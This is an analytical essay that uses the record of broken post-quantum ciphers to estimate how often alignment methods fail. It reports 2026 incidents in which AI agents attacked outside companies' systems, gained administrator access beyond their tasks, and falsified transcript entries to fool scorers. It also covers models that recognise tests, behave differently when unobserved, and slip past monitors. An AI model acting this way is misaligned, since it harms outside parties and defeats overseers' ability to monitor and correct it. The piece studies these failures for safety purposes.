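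Each of Anthropic's incidents needed only one open connection to start, but later defences limited the damage. The software library removed the malicious package within an hour, and all 15 systems that installed it apparently belonged to security companies that examine new packages in isolation. This supports Gaynor's point that an attacker often has to get past several defences in a row. AISI finds its own case less reassuring because the last defence was an alert person and the margin was sometimes narrow.

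A misaligned model is more like an insider, an employee who misuses access that the job requires, than a burglar. A company can't get much work from a model that has no access to its files, just as a bank can't lock its tellers out of the tills. AISI concludes that harm may come from capable agents with privileged access inside a research organization, as well as from people who misuse public models. By the end of the period Wijk and colleagues studied, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems.

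Employers deal with insiders by limiting what each one can access, keeping records and requiring a second person to approve anything dangerous. The same measures suit models, and some are easier to apply. A company can give a model access for a single task and withdraw it an hour later, which few employees would tolerate. It can also record every command and stop the model quickly, as AISI did when it ended all its test runs within an hour of its security alert.

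However, the records are less reliable than they look. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained at least one false entry, where an agent had disguised which command it ran. All the cases they saw were small, and the agents wanted to fool the scoring program rather than people, but the false entries could also mislead human investigators, who read the same transcripts. Anthropic's finding of no concealment therefore applies only to its four cases, not to the whole summer.

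### Rerunning and retraining a suspect

Developers can more or less return a model to the moment before it misbehaved, change one fact and see what happens, which police can't do with a human suspect. Anthropic's investigation shows how much developers can learn this way.

Mythos 5 wrote throughout its run that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly wrote that the system was real about 1% of the time. It could evidently recognize the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task stopped it from doing so.

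Anthropic then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the hints. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch made the model stop in 90% of reruns when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when given three steps earlier.

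In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it thought they were part of the simulation. These results led Anthropic to conclude by September that this belief was partly an excuse for carrying on, and that the company had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Investigators might never have found out that a human suspect's stated belief was partly an excuse.

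Developers can also examine the model's internal activity, though this is less reliable. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into short descriptions. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the description suggested that the surroundings were real. But the tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

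Retraining is the advantage with no human equivalent, because developers can train a model twice from the same starting point to see what difference a change in training makes. Anthropic produced two finished versions of Mythos 5 from a single copy saved halfway through training. One was the released version, and the other had more training in accepting limits, such as stopping when a task has become impossible. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the released version averaged 4.1 and the version with the extra training averaged 2.8.

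Anthropic had deliberately left this training out of the released model. Early versions of the exercises seemed to make the model lazy, employees found it much more usable without them, and tests at the time showed only a small loss in alignment from leaving them out. Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake. Cipher designers weakened their ciphers through similar choices, giving up some security for speed without knowing how much they were losing.

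In a simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, so it can't be sure the improvement will last. It was not tracking this fault when the newer models improved, which suggests that some alignment training helps with problems nobody has singled out, but also means the improvement was partly luck.

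### Thousands of copies with one fault

If two employees check each other's work and each has an independent 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that both are disloyal is 1 in 10,000. If two copies of one model check each other instead, and the model has a 1% chance of having a fault that makes it disloyal, the chance that both copies are disloyal is 1 in 100. The second copy adds no protection against such a fault, just as a second cipher adds none against a discovery that breaks both.

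The copies in the 2026 incidents behaved differently from one another, but their behaviour was correlated. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 went outside its task in nine of 43 runs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never joined the message board where the attack began. But of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined the attack. Copies seem to differ mainly because they meet different situations, and communication puts them all in the same situation.

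Copies also cooperated in ways that criminals find difficult. Some OpenAI agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Criminals rarely make such sacrifices for strangers. However, the agents also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict. In AISI's tests, one agent posted public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

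The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that personal AI agents connected through email and shared documents would provide the ingredients for a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next. OpenAI could stop its agents because they all ran inside the company, but agents that belong to thousands of different people have no common owner who could stop them all.

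Shared faults can also help the defender. Once researchers find a fault in one copy, they know to look for it in all of them. If the model runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can replace every copy at once with a corrected version, without waiting the months or years that some users take to install a patch.

Different companies can also share a fault. Irregular ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside companies, so using models from three developers gave less protection than it might seem.

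Speed makes all of this worse. OpenAI's agents found a working login for Hugging Face on the morning of 10 July and were running their own code on its servers by the following afternoon. Each of Anthropic's runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, whereas a person would have had to stop to sleep. An AI defender can work just as fast, but only if someone has set it to watch. AISI detected its incident through general security monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran.

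The law applies to models only through their owners. After Meta disclosed its case, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) sent a letter questioning the company's safeguards and governance. Such pressure gives developers a reason to be careful, but the prospect of prison deters some human attackers and may have no effect on a model.

### Models that recognize tests

Testing is the developers' best way to find a fault before release. Suppose a model misbehaves in one situation in 1,000. A developer who tries 3,000 typical situations has about a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. But if the model recognizes 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, only 300 can reveal the problem, and the chance falls to 26%. The developer would need 30,000 tests to get back to 95%, and no number would be enough if the model recognized every test.

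Mythos 5 answered slightly differently depending on who it thought would read its answers. When Anthropic interrupted reruns to ask the model whether its actions might do real harm, it said they might 13% of the time. This rose to 27% when the question came with a promise that the operators would not read the answer. Most answers did not change, but a small difference would be enough for a misaligned model if it appeared at the right moments.

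In the 2026 incidents, the models made the opposite mistake, treating real systems as tests. They also behaved worse when they thought nothing was real. In every simulated run where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it had written, correctly, that at least some of its surroundings were fake. A test that looks artificial could therefore make such a model seem more dangerous than it is, while making a deceptive model seem safer.

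Anthropic's tests before release missed the problem because they included no exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one, but it expects that other gaps remain and that more capable models will be better at recognizing tests. Image defences that their designers tested inadequately had the same weakness, but an image network can't tell that it is being tested.

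More capable models are also harder to supervise in ordinary use. Anthropic relied heavily on other AI models to classify what Claude had written during the incidents, because there was far too much for people to check by hand. One of its monitors, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Newer monitors that can stop a model while it works reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. As people hand more of this checking over to models, they depend more on the checking models not having the same faults as the models they check.

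### Whether there will be a second attempt

Cryptographers learned which designs were weak by watching them break. SIKE's collapse embarrassed its supporters but harmed almost nobody, and NIST carried on with other designs. Even when attackers did real damage, as Flame's makers did, the defenders were still there to replace MD5.

Yudkowsky argues that if alignment methods fail on the first model that could permanently take control from people, nobody will be able to correct the methods afterwards. Developers can practise on weaker models, but these can't show how a model behaves when it really could take control.

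adamShimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, sets this claim among six assumptions that researchers usually make without noticing:

- **Limits:** the problem has bounds that someone can estimate. Cryptographers assume a limit on the attacker's computing power, but nobody knows a useful limit on what a future AI system could work out.
- **Access:** researchers can experiment on the thing itself. The systems that worry alignment researchers most do not exist yet.
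- **Repetition:** it is safe to try, fail and try again.
- **Continuity:** what usually happens now is a good guide to what will happen later. A powerful system may deliberately bring about things that are now very unlikely.
- **Isolation:** researchers can study the problem apart from its surroundings. Attacks that measure a cipher's timing show how this fails.
- **Simple reactions:** a push in one direction has a predictable effect. A system with a goal may find another route to it.

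Other fields lack some of these, but adamShimi thinks alignment is unusual in lacking all six at once. These gaps also reinforce one another. Without a limit on how bad the first serious failure could be, it isn't safe to experiment, so researchers have to solve the problem before they have the system to study. The Apollo engineers, by contrast, saw their engines and materials fail constantly in tests, and fixed each fault until the rocket stopped breaking.

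Security also has cases, on a smaller scale, where a defense gets only one attempt. For example, once an eavesdropper has recorded an encrypted message, the sender can't change how that copy was encrypted. Wide security margins and combined encryption schemes make failure less likely in such cases, but cryptographers learned how to choose them from earlier ciphers that broke.

The main reply to Yudkowsky is that weaker models will misbehave in similar ways first, when people can still recover. The incidents in the summer of 2026 are good evidence that this can happen. Models attacked outsiders, deceived people and cooperated against their instructions, but none did lasting harm on a large scale. Developers responded by changing their training, monitoring and tests. Anthropic calls the incidents valuable warning shots and thinks current methods can probably correct the particular faults they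 exposed, while aligning extremely powerful models remains an unsolved problem.

How much warning weaker models give depends on the fault. If a fault has an independent 50% chance of showing up in each of five weaker generations, the chance of getting no warning is about 3%. But a model might hide its aims only once it is capable enough to succeed, in which case good behavior in five generations would be almost no evidence about how the sixth will behave.

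A warning also helps only if someone notices it, and in 2026 people often did not. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three companies in Anthropic's first report had not noticed that Claude had broken in. Google's cases date from May, according to the account Willison quotes, and became public in September. Anthropic found the January incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 only in August, after disclosing three others.

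These events were also rare in the records. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which together involved six runs. A person who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts with automated tools and found no other case as serious as the four. No security company could search a human attacker's past so thoroughly, but the search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts a first scan had picked out.

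People can notice a warning and still misread it at first. Anthropic's early account described its incidents as mostly operational failures. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that investigators counted 700 attackers, where earlier only one or two agents were believed responsible. In both cases people corrected the mistake within weeks, because the models were no longer acting and had left most of the evidence intact. A model that was trying to mislead its investigators would have left them less usable evidence.

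According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. Outsiders still have much less access than they do in cryptography, where anyone can download a design and attack it. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's invitation, and the company could remove confidential information from their report, although they say they noted any important removals. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its own records for at least eight weeks.

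## Turning the record into an estimate for alignment programmes

A promising alignment method is probably most like a cipher that specialists designed carefully, that survived a year of public attack, and that a cautious organization then chose for further study. NIST chose 28 such designs for the second round of its first post-quantum contest, and 10 of them (36%) had been broken by November 2023, less than five years later. Bernstein collected those counts, but he does not apply them to AI, and most of the regroupings and estimates that follow are not his.

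### What counts as one attempt

Two papers account for six of the ten broken designs. If designs broken by the same paper count as one failure, NIST's choices failed 6 times in 24 attempts, or 25%.

Merging the failures but not the successes would be inconsistent. Of the 18 designs that survived, 12 rely on lattices. If one discovery could break all 12, they are closer to one success than to twelve. Counting them as one gives 6 failures in 13 attempts, or 46%. One could go further and treat each kind of mathematics as a single attempt. The 28 designs used five kinds: lattices, error-correcting codes, quadratic equations, isogenies and hash functions.

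| What counts as one attempt | Failures | Attempts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each design | 10 | 28 | 36% |
| Designs that fell to the same paper count once | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| The 12 surviving lattice designs also count once | 6 | 13 | 46% |
| Each kind of mathematics, which fails if all its designs broke | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Each kind of mathematics, which fails if any of its designs broke | 3 | 5 | 60% |

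None of these rows is clearly the right one. Lattice designs can fail together or one at a time. A simple attack broke Round2, a lattice design that NIST left out, but did not affect the other lattice designs. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), Bernstein points out that the lattice problem named in Kyber's security claims is only part of what an attacker could target. The 12 lattice designs therefore count as more than one attempt but fewer than twelve.

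The samples are also small. Even if the 13 attempts were independent, 6 failures would give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 75% for the underlying failure rate. For 6 failures in 24, the interval is about 10% to 47%.

### What the figure measures

All but the last two rows of the table measure only how often someone published, within about five years, an attack on a fully specified design that took less computation than searching for an AES-128 key. Bernstein left out faulty software. He also left out attacks that time a computer or make its hardware malfunction, because the designs' stated security goals do not cover them. A cipher in use can also fail in any of these ways.

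In another respect the question is too strict, because only four of the ten broken designs fell to practical attacks. Counting only those four gives a failure rate of 14% for the 28 designs, 17% for the 24 attempts and 31% for the 13.

Five years is also a short time. If 25% of the remaining designs failed every five years, 68% would fail within twenty. But designs may not keep failing at that rate, since the AES finalists have held up for much longer. Bernstein mentions a model by Daniel Brown in which every cipher breaks eventually, and objects that no result could count against it, because any unbroken cipher could still be broken later.

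The contests differ from alignment most in how precisely their goals are defined. Their figures don't measure how often people achieve a goal as vague as building a model that "does what its developers intend". The figures apply best to the parts of alignment that someone could specify and attack, such as a safeguard that should never let a model help make a chemical weapon.

### Which way the differences push

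Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects reference classes for AI disasters and recommends treating them as a starting point. In a footnote he suggests asking how much each further argument should multiply the odds. Some of the differences between ciphers and alignment methods are easier to treat this way than others:

| Difference from the cipher record | Effect on the chance of failure | Can anyone measure the effect? |
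|---|---|---|
| Many broken ciphers were safe in practice | Lowers it | Yes, by counting only practical attacks |
| Developers can repair a method after an attack | Lowers it | Partly, by following repaired ciphers |
| The method must last longer than five years | Raises it | Partly, from older ciphers |
| Nothing may be searching for flaws | Lowers it, perhaps a great deal | Not yet |
| The model may become more capable than its testers | Raises it | Not yet |
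| Nobody agrees on a test for failure | Probably raises it, and hides failures | Not yet |

A failure that developers cannot undo belongs in a separate calculation, because it raises the cost of failing without making failure more likely.

Suppose the differences nobody can measure together raise or lower the odds of failure by a factor of four. A 25% chance of failure (odds of 1 to 3) would then become either 57% or 8%, and a 46% chance would become either 77% or 18%. The range from 8% to 77% is too wide to be much use, and most of its width comes from the factor of four, which has no evidence behind it.

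More data may not narrow the estimate. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* contrasts AI with asteroids. Astronomers can collect data without waiting for a catastrophic impact, and enough data will bring people to the same estimate whatever they assumed at first. People who disagree about advanced AI may start from such different descriptions of the problem that no available observation settles their disagreement. This argument seems right about how capable a future model might become, but it is less convincing about whether training produces models with aims of their own, since researchers can study that in existing models.

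### Ten designs are not ten chances

Pursuing several designs at once improves a programme's chances only if developers can tell which are sound before relying on one. Suppose they have ten independent designs, each with a 50% chance of being sound. The chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. But if they cannot tell the designs apart, whichever they pick still has only a 50% chance of being sound.

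Public attack helps them choose between designs. Of the 33 entries to NIST's contest that are now broken, 21 (64%) were broken in the first round. The round caught a smaller share of all unsound designs if other entries have flaws nobody has found. Suppose a test catches 64% of unsound designs and never rejects a sound one. Of the ten designs, about five sound ones and two unsound ones would pass, so a design that passed would have about a 74% chance of being sound. That is a real improvement but still far below 99.9%.

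Cryptographers can sometimes use two methods instead of choosing one, as when browsers pair ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method. This proved useful in December 2026, when Valsorda suspected that the elliptic-curve half was weak. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that the undisclosed weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. If that is right, ML-KEM protects the traffic even if Valsorda is right about the other half. Most website certificates still lack this protection, because the pairing only keeps what people send secret.

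Alignment methods are harder to combine. A second layer of encryption leaves the first intact, but a second round of training changes the same numbers in the model that the first round set. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes several current training methods as largely compatible. Other methods depend on a model learning its abilities and its alignment together, or on a new kind of model.

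Even methods that do combine may share a weakness. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where harm follows only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 1 in 10 billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is 10%, the same as with one technique. Adding just a 1% chance of something that defeats all ten to the independent case would raise the chance of harm to about 1%, which is 100 million times as high.

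If all ten designs rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is sound cannot exceed 80%. Another hundred designs built on that assumption would not raise that limit.

Dung and Mai judged which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven alignment techniques. Three of the cheapest techniques train a model on people's ratings, on another AI model's ratings, or on answers from a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

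- abilities that grow very far or very suddenly
- a model that becomes deceptive early in training
- narrow training that accidentally makes a model misbehave much more widely
- tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it
- alignment training that carries over badly to new situations

The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses were the most expensive. One is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals. In the other, people break each task into pieces for weaker models to solve. A company under pressure to compete has little reason to choose either, much as judges who reward speed in a cipher contest may pass over slower ciphers.

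These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call them highly uncertain. Their table and text disagree about whether the task-splitting method is vulnerable to deception. But their advice about what to add to a collection of techniques does not depend on the details of these judgements. Suppose the existing technique fails in 10% of cases. Adding a technique that fails in only 5% of cases, all among those 10%, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding a worse technique that fails in 20% of cases, independently of the first, leaves a 2% chance.

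NIST's own collection of post-quantum algorithms is less varied than it looks. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, three of the four standards NIST selected in 2022 rely on lattices. A fifth algorithm, HQC, uses error-correcting codes.

### The dispute over reference classes

Some people doubt that we can learn anything useful about advanced AI from past cases. Yudkowsky set out the objection in 2010 in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He accepted that predicting from past cases works for homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they usually finished. The prediction worked because the new essay was no more different from the old ones than they were from each other. Without that similarity, he argued, each side picks the past cases that suit it, which he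 called "reference class tennis".

The record of ciphers and image defences is well suited to this game. An optimist can cite the ten AES and SHA-3 finalists, none of which has a serious break under normal use, while a pessimist can cite the nine published image defences, seven of which failed. Bernstein limited his freedom to choose examples by studying a well-known set of designs and selections that NIST had made. Someone who compares alignment with ciphers has no such constraint, and an alignment method differs from a cipher far more than two ciphers differ from each other.

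Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, calls a comparison like this an analogy, which is like a reference class but has fewer cases and weaker similarities. He complains that people use "outside view" for everything from real statistics to a feeling that an idea sounds too strange, which gives their intuitions the good reputation of reference classes. He roughly guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. He wants people to drop the phrase and say what they are doing, but he still thinks highly of reference classes. By his standard, the record of 6 failures in 24 attempts is a reference class for new post-quantum designs and an analogy for alignment.

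Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments using such numbers. They argue that no past event resembles human extinction by AI closely enough to guide the choice of reference class, so analysts must choose by intuition. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and experienced forecasters' was 0.38%, even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

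Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate that it could take about 100 million forecasts to expose a forecaster who slightly overstates very small risks. Alignment methods would require far fewer cases if they fail as often as ciphers do. About 30 independent methods would usually be enough to distinguish a 25% failure rate from a 50% one.

The economist Robin Hanson had defended looser comparisons years earlier. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, part of an email exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson (2005) denied that past cases need to be nearly identical to the new one. He suggested that even a supposedly unique event belongs to the class of events that someone predicted would be unlike anything before. Replying to the 2010 essay, he said he had never meant to end the argument and proposed comparing how well each side's concepts had worked in the past.

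Freitas-Groff answers the tennis objection by arguing that trading reference classes is informative, because it shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his own reference classes, the average chance of extinction is about 0.005% for known threats such as asteroids, and 6.7% for species that had to live alongside a much more intelligent newcomer. Readers can then debate whether AI is more like an asteroid or a more intelligent species.

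The best experimental support for reference classes comes from political forecasting. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a randomized trial of a one-hour training module that covered, among other things, the outside view. Over four years, people who took it forecast about 6% to 12% more accurately than people who did not. But most of the questions resolved within a year, and few if any asked anything like whether an untried technology will work.

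*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities lets others see who turns out to be right. This is a good reason to write down an estimate for a particular method and date, but doing so does not make a figure based on ciphers more accurate.

A comparison with large projects on fixed problems, such as the Moon landing, would help show how much an opponent matters. The construction averages that Cantarelli and colleagues collected cannot provide this comparison because they measure cost overruns, and a dam can cost twice its budget and still work. A list of famous successes cannot provide it either, because it leaves out abandoned projects. A fair comparison would need a list of projects and their goals that someone wrote down before the results were known.

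### What to ask of a programme

The cipher record is a better guide to how an alignment programme should work than to its chance of success. An organization deciding whether to fund or rely on such a programme can first ask who outside it has tried to defeat its methods. Those attackers need a precise description of each method, a definition of failure and a reward for finding failures. Anthropic described its attack on HAWK as cryptography research working as intended, since HAWK was only a candidate and protected nobody's data. Alignment researchers could run similar contests, publishing the full list of methods before the attacks begin and counting how many fail. Within a few years, those counts might give them a reference class of their own.

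AI models could do much of the attacking. Green, quoted in Willison, hopes that AI attacks on new ciphers will give people real confidence in the mathematical problems that survive. For alignment, surviving such attacks would justify confidence only if the attacking models do not share the faults they are looking for.

A programme should also estimate how much worse conditions could get before its method fails. Cryptographers measure this by how many of a cipher's rounds an attack can break. An alignment team might measure how far a method holds up as tasks get longer, models get more capable or an attacker gets more attempts. If a method passes its tests but fails under slightly harder conditions, it has almost no safety margin, and the team should expect it to fail on later models.

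Diversity is harder to judge from outside, because methods with different names may rely on the same assumption. A funder can ask which single discovery would defeat the most methods in a programme, then fund work that would survive it, even if that work looks less promising on its own. CIRG gave standards bodies similar advice.

Finally, a method needs time under attack before anyone depends on it. Bernstein notes that any process that discards broken designs has a perfect record on the day it makes its choice, and flaws in the designs it kept show up only later. The same is true of a company that releases only models that have passed its tests. But time helps only if capable attackers spend it trying to break the method. According to Qtonic Quantum, HAWK had been open to attack since 2022, four years before Mythos found its weakness.
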